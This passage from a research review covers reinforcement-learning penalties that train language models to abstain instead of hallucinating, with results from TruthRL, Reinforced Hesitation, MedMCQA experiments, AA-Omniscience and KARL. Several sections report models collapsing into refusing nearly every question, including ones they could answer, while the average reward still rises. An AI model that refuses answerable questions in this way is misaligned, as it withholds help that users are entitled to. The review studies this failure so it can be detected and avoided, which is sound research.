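The drawback of removing the division is that large penalties then produce large updates. In the worked group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, a penalty of 9 has nine times the effect of a penalty of 1. When He and colleagues mixed penalties without scaling down the largest ones, the model's abstention rate fluctuated sharply. In their final method, they phased in the scaling during training.

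*GDPO* (2026) reports a more complete failure in training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. With the division, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format, averaged over five runs, and without it none did. This shows that the division can be important for stable learning, but the experiment had two rewards and no penalty for hallucination, so it does not predict what will happen in penalty training.

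Research on models that state probabilities has found a similar distortion. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division pushes models toward overconfident predictions, and *AlphaBet* (2026) finds that it harms the stated probabilities much more than the ranking of outcomes.

In penalty training, too, GRPO preserves the order of the rewards better than the distances between them. Subtracting the mean and dividing by a positive number don't change which of two replies has the higher score, so an abstention always has a higher advantage than a wrong answer in the same group, for any positive λ. GRPO can therefore teach a model quite reliably that abstaining is better than being wrong. It is much less reliable at teaching how much better, which determines how many right answers the model should give up to avoid an error.

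## Measured effects on errors, correct answers and abstention

Wei and colleagues (preprint September 2025, ICML 2026) trained two open models with a penalty of 1, which cut the models' errors by at least 60%. Most of the removed errors became abstentions. Averaged over four question sets, the share of correct answers rose in only one of the four combinations of model and setting.

### TruthRL with and without documents

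Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on questions from CRAG. They tested both models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in that training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. In one setting the models answered from memory, and in the other they used retrieved documents, which were web pages for CRAG and Wikipedia passages for the other datasets. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, and a larger Llama model graded the answers.

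The table gives averages over the four sets. Wei and colleagues report the rates of right and wrong answers, and the abstention rate is the remainder. "Prompting" refers to the model before this training.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | | |
| Llama, prompting | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
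| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen, prompting | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| **With documents** | | | | |
| Llama, prompting | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Llama, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
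| Qwen, prompting | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 45% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 49% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 72% |

When Llama answered from memory, the three-way reward eliminated most of its errors, cutting the error rate by 32.6 percentage points compared with prompting. Abstentions rose by 33.7 points and correct answers fell by 1.1. Qwen showed the same pattern, with correct answers falling by 4.1 points.

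With documents, Llama's rate of correct answers rose by 14.5 points over prompting under the binary reward, so reinforcement learning helped the model use the documents. The gain under the three-way reward was less than half as large, at 6.7 points. Qwen's rate rose by 9.3 points under the binary reward and fell by one point under the three-way reward.

The binary models answered almost everything, so they also allow a rough estimate of how many right answers were lost through abstention. On questions from memory, the three-way Llama model abstained on 48.5 more questions per hundred than the binary one, with 42.8 fewer errors and 5.7 fewer right answers. This implies that the binary model got about 12% of those extra questions right. The same calculation gives 15% for Qwen from memory and 21 to 22% for both models with documents. Under a penalty of 1, a model should abstain when its chance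 of being right is below 50%, so most of these abstentions were justified. However, the estimate treats two separately trained models as if they were one, and an average of 12% may still include some questions that the model should have answered.

Wei and colleagues score each model's truthfulness as the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a model that always abstains scores zero. After training with the three-way reward, both models still scored below zero on MuSiQue, with and without documents, as did Qwen on NaturalQuestions without documents. The lowest of these scores was Llama's −7.7 on MuSiQue without documents, though this was much better than its −54.2 before training. Llama abstained on 76% of the questions and got only about a third of the rest right, when it should have answered only those it had at least an even chance of getting right.

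### Whether the models abstain on the right questions

A model could reduce its errors by abstaining at random, so the comparison with other training methods matters. R-Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, finds questions the model cannot answer and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. Wei and colleagues used it as a baseline and changed a question's target answer to "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled replies was right.

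When answering from memory, the R-Tuning version of Llama abstained on 46.6% of questions, almost as many as the 48.5% for the version trained with the three-way reward. But the R-Tuning version got 19.9% of all questions right and 33.5% wrong, while the three-way version got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong. Since neither method supplies many new facts, much of the difference probably comes from which questions each model declined.

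The other baselines were less effective at cutting errors without losing right answers. After fine-tuning on its own successful reasoning, Llama still answered 56.8% of questions wrong. RLKF, an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching refusal, reduced errors to 34.7%, with 24.9% right. When the model was given documents, it answered 51.1% wrong after training on a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies. Refreshing that set in repeated rounds lowered errors to 31.7% in the third round, but they then rose to 42.8%. GRPO, which learns from new replies throughout training, lowered errors to 18.8%.

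Wei and colleagues also tested difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. Given documents, Llama trained with the penalty abstained on 84.5% of these questions and answered 15.5% wrongly, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all of them. This shows that the penalty led the model to decline questions it had almost no chance of answering correctly. The result can't show whether the model also declines questions it could answer, because this set contained almost none.

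Questions that name two candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", encourage guessing. The gain on these questions was different because most of the fall in errors became correct answers rather than abstentions. Before training, Llama got 49.5% of them right and 39.8% wrong. Afterwards it got 68.9% right and 16.5% wrong, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. These percentages could come from as few as 103 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

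After training on CRAG with the penalty, Llama's share of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose slightly from 83.0% to 84.6%. Errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and abstention rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. The R-Tuning version, trained on supervised labels, declined 91.3% of the same problems and got 2.4% right, although the original model could solve most of them. In this comparison, training with the penalty generalized to a new subject far better than training on supervised labels.

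Larger models also made fewer errors after training, though they had less room to improve. On CRAG with documents, Qwen2.5 32B's error rate fell from 27.1% to 18.2%, and its share of correct answers rose from 56.2% to 58.2%. Llama 3.3 70B's average error rate over the four sets fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its share of correct answers rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. The 70B model was also the grader. When Wei and colleagues regraded the 8B model's CRAG answers with two other models, the 8B model's error rate changed by about one percentage point.

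### Changing what an abstention earns

Wei and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as correct answers on questions that R-Tuning had labelled as unknown to the model. Adding this to the binary reward reduced Llama's errors with documents from 47.7% to 38.3%, but adding it to the three-way reward left errors almost unchanged (18.9% instead of 18.8%) and lowered the truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date because they were based on what the model knew before training, and its ability changed as training continued.

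They also varied the abstention reward on all questions, while a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents. The last two columns give each model's score with penalties of 1 and 3, in points per hundred questions.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
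|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of zero gives the best balance. But they compare the models by truthfulness score, which subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer and so favours the model trained with that penalty. If each wrong answer is penalised 3 points, the model trained with λ = 3 scores highest.

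Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 produced 9.7 more abstentions per hundred questions, with 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer errors. About 63% of the additional abstentions thus replaced right answers. This is consistent with the change in the threshold from 50% to 75%, under which the model should now decline questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. The penalty's size evidently had some effect here despite the division by the group's standard deviation, presumably because a model with documents produces many groups that contain all three kinds of reply. One run at each of three small penalties is little evidence about larger ones.

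The grader mattered more than any of these changes. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded answers in training with a rule-based check, Llama abstained on 96.4% of the CRAG questions and answered the other 3.6% wrongly. A check that matches text can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If this happens often, the model's measured chance of success falls below the threshold even on questions it can answer, and abstaining brings a higher reward.

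### Reinforced Hesitation on logic puzzles

*Honesty over Accuracy* tests a much wider range of penalties, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. The experiment trained a separate copy of Qwen3 1.7B for each of six values of λ from 0 to 20, using 80,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes five to seven people, some who always tell the truth and others who always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. Training used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the updates reflected the full size of the penalty.

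The paper has no single table of results, so the figures below combine rates it states with some calculated from its scores. For example, the model trained with λ = 5 scored 0.659 with no penalty for errors and 0.547 with a 20-point penalty for each error, which implies that it answered 65.9% of questions correctly and about 0.6% incorrectly.

| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
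|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% | 16% | about 0% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 77.5% | 3% | 19.5% | 95–96% |
| 2 | 67% | not stated | about 2% | up to 30% | 97% |
| 5 | 83% | 66% | 0.6% | 33.5% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | about 60% | under 1% | about 40% | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 had by far the largest effect on errors, removing about 13 per hundred puzzles, but it also removed 6 correct answers. Raising it from 1 to 5 removed another 2 or 3 errors and nearly 12 correct answers. Chow's rule predicts this pattern. At λ = 20, the model declined every puzzle, although a model that could identify the puzzles it was able to solve would still have scored higher by answering them.

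The models abstained mostly on harder puzzles. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 10, it abstained on more than 95% of the hard puzzles and still only about 10% of the easy ones. About a quarter of the way through training in that run, it was abstaining on about 90% of all puzzles, including nearly all the easy ones, and it then gradually resumed answering. A developer who stopped training then would have concluded that a penalty of 10 makes the model useless.

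Each model was also scored under penalties other than the one it was trained with. The model trained without a penalty scored highest when errors carried no penalty, but it scored −2.36 per puzzle when each error lost 20 points. The best model for a given scoring penalty was usually one trained with a similar penalty, though not always the identical one. At a scoring penalty of 20, the λ = 10 model scored highest with 0.559, just ahead of the λ = 5 model's 0.547. At a scoring penalty of 10, the λ = 5 model would score about 0.60, slightly more than the λ = 10 model's reward of up to 0.58 in training. Raising the training penalty above 5 therefore improved scores very little on these puzzles, even for a user who considered errors extremely harmful.

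The λ = 1 model sometimes abstained on puzzles it could solve. When it had up to 64 attempts at each puzzle and stopped at its first answer, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. The extra attempts turned 19 abstentions per hundred puzzles into answers, 15 of them (79%) right. Each attempt follows a different line of reasoning, and the model may decline when one line fails and answer when another reaches a solution. Forcing it to answer after a failed attempt might have produced an error, so the 79% does not necessarily mean that it abstained too often, even though it is well above the 50% threshold. Results from the λ = 0 model, which always answers, support this reading. It answered about 19 more puzzles per hundred than the λ = 1 model did on a single attempt, but got only 6 more right.

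A second arrangement passed each puzzle from the strictest working model to the least strict until one answered. It got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 attempts. Users who can handle declined questions another way can therefore recover some of the coverage lost to a penalty. Repeated attempts are less likely to help with a fact the model never learned, such as a birthday.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of λ. A reply longer than 4,096 tokens (word fragments) lost 1.5λ points in total, compared with λ for a wrong answer. Before training, about 90% of replies to hard puzzles exceeded this limit, so a short "I don't know" avoided the length penalty as well as the penalty for a wrong answer. The λ = 0 model had no length penalty and needed slightly different training settings. The reported error rates are also partly inconsistent. The main text gives rates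 below 2% for every positive penalty, but the figures for λ = 1 imply about 3%, and an appendix caption gives 10 to 15% for penalties of 10 and above. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the broad tradeoff, which appears in several independent parts of the results.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Small penalties can also have large effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions. They added "I don't know" as an option. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the reward for abstaining ranged from −0.5 to 0.3. The table shows those rewards as penalties.

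| λ | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| 0.33 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| 0.6 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 1 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 1.86 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3, or penalties between 0.6 and 1.86, reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. No single setting in that range worked for both models, Granite and Qwen. Granite stopped answering altogether at the only penalty that clearly reduced Qwen's errors.

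The comparison also depends on the baseline. The original Qwen model made 32.5% errors when it had no option to abstain, and 27.3% when it did. Compared with the 27.3% baseline, a penalty of 1 left the error rate at 27% and lowered correct answers by almost 10 points. Only the penalty of 1.86 clearly reduced errors, by 17 per hundred questions, but it also reduced correct answers by 17 per hundred. With about 100 test questions, a rate of 27% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

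Accuracy may explain the difference between the models as much as size does. Before training, Granite got 48% of its attempted answers right, just below the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1. If it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, declining nearly every question would be close to its best option. A penalty of 1.86 raises the threshold to 65%. Qwen started at 71%, above both thresholds. A penalty that seems moderate for one model can therefore lead a less accurate one to decline most questions.

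Open-ended questions caused the opposite problem, too little abstention. On MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, Granite abstained in only 0.03% of its replies before training, even though the prompt allowed it to. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention for GRPO to reinforce. After training with λ = 0.6, the model never abstained. Its errors still fell from 54% to 34%, because reinforcement learning raised its correct answers from 46% to 66%.

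To teach Granite to abstain, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1/3, it answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halves the errors of the original model and lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, however, it gives 31 fewer right answers per hundred questions and only 8 fewer wrong ones. It would score higher than that model only if the penalty for a wrong answer were almost 4 points.

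Choosing the examples by what the model got wrong, as R-Tuning does, gave a worse result on MATH, with 21.3% of replies right, 33.7% wrong and 44.4% abstentions. Jha and colleagues attribute this to how often the model had learned to abstain. After the supervised stage, about 60% of its replies were "I don't know", compared with about 30% when they chose the examples at random, and reinforcement learning did not reverse this. They suggest using fewer such examples.

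The supervised stage could outweigh the penalty. On the medical questions with λ = 1, Granite abstained 78% of the time after reinforcement learning alone and 7% when R-Tuning came first. On MATH, R-Tuning followed by the same penalty led to 96% abstention. How often a model abstains therefore depends on the model, the questions and the earlier training as well as on λ.

### Deployed models

AA-Omniscience regularly measures errors and abstentions in the most widely used models, which are far larger than the ones in these experiments. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The questions cover 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Models answer from memory, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main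 score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would have received for refusing every question. Such a model would have come fourth. The current version, v1.1, launched in October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so the two halves of the table below are not directly comparable. The wrong-answer figures and the last column are calculated from published scores and rounded.

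| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original version, 2025** | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | about −6 |
| **Version 1.1, October 2026** | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

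Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score because it makes far fewer errors. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Both models score well above zero, which is what a model would get by always refusing.

The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. It should be read together with accuracy, because a model can achieve a low rate by refusing nearly everything it does not know, however little it does know. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but it is not among the three highest scorers, which implies that it got no more than about 49% of the questions right. In an earlier edition of the results, Artificial Analysis listed a very small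 model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88% on the original questions, which means it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly. Google's newer model, Carbon, has a hallucination rate of 11% on the new questions. The exact difference is hard to interpret because the questions changed, but a fall this large suggests that Carbon is much more likely to abstain.

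These results do not show how the models were trained. Either a penalty or supervised examples of abstention could produce a low error rate. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, Qwen made fewer errors from memory after R-Tuning (11.3%) than after training with the penalty (12.9%), but it also gave only about half as many right answers. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks outcomes according to the behaviour the company wants, but this ranking does not show whether the training reward contained a penalty, or how large it was.

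## Why training can drift into refusing almost everything

Under a penalty of 1, a model scores best by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, but training does not always produce this behavior. In the pilot study for *KARL* (April 2026), researchers at Tsinghua University trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with this penalty on NaturalQuestions. Abstention rose rapidly in the first steps, while the share of right answers fell. With a binary reward, the same model stopped abstaining and its share of right answers rose.

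The researchers repeated the comparison with 64, 128 and 256 questions per update. Under the three-way reward, right answers dropped early in training at all three sizes. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question. All the replies in each group then received the same reward, so training had no further effect and the model did not recover.

The fixed reward did not always lead to total refusal. In the main results, for which the researchers tried all three batch sizes, Llama abstained on 53.6% of the NaturalQuestions test set and Qwen2.5 7B on 83.0%. A model that still answers occasionally can recover, as the λ = 10 model in *Honesty over Accuracy* did on logic puzzles.

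*KARL* attributes the early rise in abstention to groups of replies that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where an abstention always has a positive advantage. The researchers sampled eight replies per question from Llama and Qwen, using NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. They set aside the groups that cannot affect abstention, such as those with only one kind of reply. Groups of wrong answers and abstentions predominated among the rest.

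Such groups explain the penalty's intended effect, more abstention on questions the model gets wrong, but not why the model also stops answering questions it knows. Che and colleagues (August 2026) offer an explanation for the latter.

### How hard questions suppress answers to easy ones

A model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes it more likely to decline one question can do the same for others. Che and colleagues represent this with a general tendency to answer, shared by all questions, and an adjustment for the model's confidence on each one. Every training question moves the general tendency, so whether it rises or falls depends on whether answering gains or loses points on average.

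Suppose that 80% of the training questions are hard and 20% are easy, as in the main experiment, and that the model gets 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones right. With λ = 4.5, the answer threshold is 82%, so the model should answer only the easy questions.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training questions | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of being right | 25% | 95% |
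| Expected score of answering | −3.125 | +0.725 |
| Contribution to the average | −2.5 | +0.145 |

The hard questions reduce the model's general tendency to answer about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones increase it. The model therefore becomes less likely to answer either kind, even though it gains points whenever it answers an easy question.

The model could still keep answering the easy questions if it learned to treat them differently from the hard ones. But it learns this only from replies that attempt an answer, and those are becoming rarer. If each question had its own independent parameter, the hard questions could not affect the easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that such a model would settle close to Chow's rule.

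### How the reward signal and the KL term fade together

Developers often try to prevent large changes of this kind by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets its strength.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question. Training changes p through the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)). A small change in v changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to v is the expected score of answering multiplied by this factor, so it is close to zero when the model rarely answers.

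The KL term contains the same factor. If v₀ is the starting model's log-odds, then

d(KL)/dv = p(1 − p)(v − v₀).

The pull back toward the starting model is proportional to how far the log-odds have moved, multiplied by the same factor that weakens the reward signal. As answering becomes rare, this factor shrinks much faster than the distance grows, so the pull weakens.

If a model starts out answering 88% of the time, its log-odds have moved by about 2.0 when it answers half the time, and the product of distance and factor is 0.50. When it answers only one question in a thousand, its log-odds have moved by 8.9, but the product is 0.009. The pull is about 56 times weaker, although the model is more than four times as far from its starting point.

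The total KL penalty for refusing everything is also limited. For this model the KL divergence would be about 2.1, so with β = 0.001 the penalty is about 0.002 points per question. On the mix of questions above, refusing everything scores about 2 points more per question than answering 88% of them. In one model calibrated to benchmark results, Che and colleagues find that β would have to exceed 0.116 for the starting model to score better than total refusal. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range.

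Exchanging the two models in the divergence formula would make the penalty grow without limit as answering disappeared, so the model would keep answering at a low rate roughly proportional to β. Standard training calculates the divergence in the other direction. A bonus for varied replies, another common way to prevent a model from settling on one behaviour, fades in the same way as the usual KL term.

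The collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The same parameters govern the decision for every question, and the confidence signal they use has a limited range.
- During training, the model itself chooses between answering and abstaining.

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. Without the limited range, a strong enough signal could outweigh the model's low general tendency to answer, and the model would resume answering the questions it was most sure of.

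In one simulation, the model had a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. With λ = 4.5, the model ended up declining every question, although the best policy with a clear confidence signal would have answered 47% of them. This did not happen with λ = 1. The average chance of being right was 55%, above the 50% threshold, so answering everything gained points.

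### Why the average reward rises

A model that refuses every question scores 0, while one that answers every question in the 80/20 mix scores an average of −2.36 per question. A model can therefore raise its average reward by answering fewer questions, even if it refuses easy questions as often as hard ones.

| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer every question | −2.36 |
| Answer 10% of each kind | −0.24 |
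| Answer 1% of each kind | −0.02 |
| Refuse every question | 0 |
| Answer all the easy questions and no hard ones | +0.145 |

A developer watching only the average reward would see it climb quickly and then level off, as it often does in successful training. Che and colleagues prove that during the collapse, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so training ten times as long leaves about a tenth of the loss.

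The reward curve rises toward zero, which is a warning sign because a model that followed the penalty's rule would earn more than zero on this mix. A clearer check is to track how often the model answers questions it reliably gets right.

### The collapse in whole models

Che and colleagues tested their account on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model got 15 to 35% of the hard questions right and at least 90% of the easy ones. The first token of every reply had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly from the model. A refusal ended the reply immediately. Their training method did not divide by the standard deviation, so the effective penalty of one did not affect the result.

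On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the median probability of answering was 1.000 at the start. After ten training steps it was between 0.004 and 0.008 in all three runs, which used different random seeds, and by step 8,000 it was below 0.00002.

The model could still answer most of the questions correctly. Che and colleagues made it answer each of the 500 questions 256 times at several points in training, and 94 to 97% of these forced answers were right. At each point, they could say with 95% confidence that the model's chance of being right was above the 82% threshold for at least 432 of the questions. The model was therefore refusing questions that it should have answered even under this fairly severe penalty.

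To test whether the hard questions caused the collapse, Che and colleagues ran a control that removed the reward signal from those questions but kept their KL term and used the same random numbers. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. The collapse can therefore be traced to the rewards on the hard questions.

They also measured the size of each term's gradient, which shows how strongly that term pushes on the model's parameters. On a fixed set of questions, the collapsed model's reward gradient was zero and its KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in the control run, the reward gradient was 108. Average reward rose over the first stretch of training in two of the three runs. In the third, the model had fully collapsed before that stretch ended.

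The experiment with Qwen2.5-7B consisted of a single run. When it had the option to refuse, the model initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it was refusing almost everything, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The control run, from the same starting point, reached 0.93 within ten steps.

The 7B model then partly recovered. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, its median probability of answering an easy question returned to 1.0, but the mean ended at only 0.65. The theory predicts this late recovery, because the model very slowly shifts its few remaining answers toward questions where answering has a higher expected reward than refusing. The 1.5B model did not recover within 8,000 steps.

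Other experiments on abstention are much shorter. *KARL* trained for one pass over 19,200 questions, or 75 to 300 steps at the batch sizes it tried, and *TIAR* trained for 20 steps. These counts are not directly comparable, because a step can change one model more than another. But a model that needed thousands of steps to recover would probably still be refusing at the end of a run of ordinary length.

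### How often the conditions hold

Che and colleagues deliberately chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they set a high penalty for wrong answers. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing in its first token. Most models can reason first or phrase a refusal in many ways, and the study did not test refusals of that kind. All the runs used one family of models and short factual questions, and the work is a preprint. It shows that a whole language model can collapse into refusing almost everything, but it does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

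Che and colleagues' proofs cover simpler models than the ones they trained. In an ordinary language model, the same parameters produce both answers and refusals, and the theorem that extends the analysis to whole replies does not cover this case. The training runs are therefore evidence that the effect also occurs in models the proofs don't cover, but the predicted speed of the collapse has less support in those models. They tested that prediction mainly on the small component with four parameters.

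A model that answers every question may well lose points in many real cases. On AA-Omniscience, nearly all the models tested at its launch scored below zero with a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues argue that training these models on such questions with that penalty would at first push them toward refusal. They assume that each model declines whenever its confidence is below a sharp cutoff. The benchmark's questions are also deliberately difficult, and a developer could train on easier ones.

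The results in *KARL* fit this condition. Before training, Llama got 41% of its attempted answers on NaturalQuestions right and Qwen 34%, both below the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1. Qwen, which was further below the threshold, abstained more after training. But these runs had no control like the one Che and colleagues used, so they do not show that hard questions caused the loss of right answers on easier ones.

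Wei and colleagues used the same penalty in TruthRL without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, suggesting that carefully chosen training questions, or questions accompanied by retrieved documents, may make answering earn more reward on average than refusing. They add that a rising reward is not evidence against a collapse into refusal.

The suggestion is plausible for the runs with documents, where Llama got 52.2% right on average after training with a binary reward. It fits less well when the model answers from memory. The binary version of Llama answered every CRAG question from memory and got 42.8% right. Under a penalty of 1, answering everything would therefore lose points, but only about 0.14 per question, compared with 2.36 in the mix above. This smaller loss may push the model toward refusal slowly enough for it to learn which questions to decline. No published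 experiment has varied the average loss in whole models to find how large it must be for the collapse to begin.

Che and colleagues recommend training the model to report its confidence, so that it never has to choose between answering and abstaining during training. Other researchers keep that choice but change the reward for abstaining.

### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

*KARL* uses each group of eight replies to estimate whether the model knows the answer. If at least one reply is right, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores −1. If none is right, an abstention scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. The estimate changes as the model learns, unlike labels made before training.

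This reward does not solve the early problem by itself, because an abstention still has a positive advantage in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions. Training is therefore split into two halves. In the first half, a random 50% of the questions use a binary reward, under which those groups have no effect, and the rest use the new reward so that the model continues to abstain sometimes. In the second half, all questions use the new reward.

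The table gives results on NaturalQuestions. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
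| Qwen, fixed three-way reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, *KARL* | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

After training with the new method, both models gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than before, but they gave more wrong answers than with the fixed reward. Llama gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per hundred questions than with the fixed reward, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. Qwen scored higher at λ = 1 with the fixed reward, even though it declined five out of six questions. On three other question sets, both models scored higher at λ = 1 with the new method.

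*KARL* ranks the methods by a different measure, called Rely. *KARL*'s own method scores highest for both models on all four question sets, except for Qwen on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, where the fixed reward scores higher. Rely gives zero both to a model that refuses everything and to one that gets everything wrong, so it favours methods that preserve coverage, even where a penalty of 1 would favour more abstention.

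The extra wrong answers result from the new reward. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. A group of eight attempts will include at least one right answer 83% of the time, and the reward will then treat the question as known and penalise abstention. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers would instead favour abstaining. The method prevents some over-abstention partly by lowering the standard for answering, which depends on the group size. Groups of four more often contain no right answer, and with them Llama abstained on 56.8% of questions, compared with 40.6% with groups of eight.

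The reward used in the first half of training affects how many questions the model ends up answering. When the researchers used only the new reward from the start, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%. When they used the binary reward for all questions in the first half, the model stopped abstaining entirely. This left no abstentions for the second half to reinforce, and the model still answered every question at the end, getting 44.5% wrong.

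The choice of training questions can have the same effect. After training on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on only 0.5% of the test set and got 51.0% wrong. An easy training set avoids the condition for collapse, but the model may then fail too rarely to learn to abstain.

### Correcting excess refusals during training

Training can also push a model toward refusing when it has to look up its answers, because searching takes several steps and refusing takes only one. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to search Wikipedia for facts and combine them. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned 0, and they tried several fixed rewards for abstaining.

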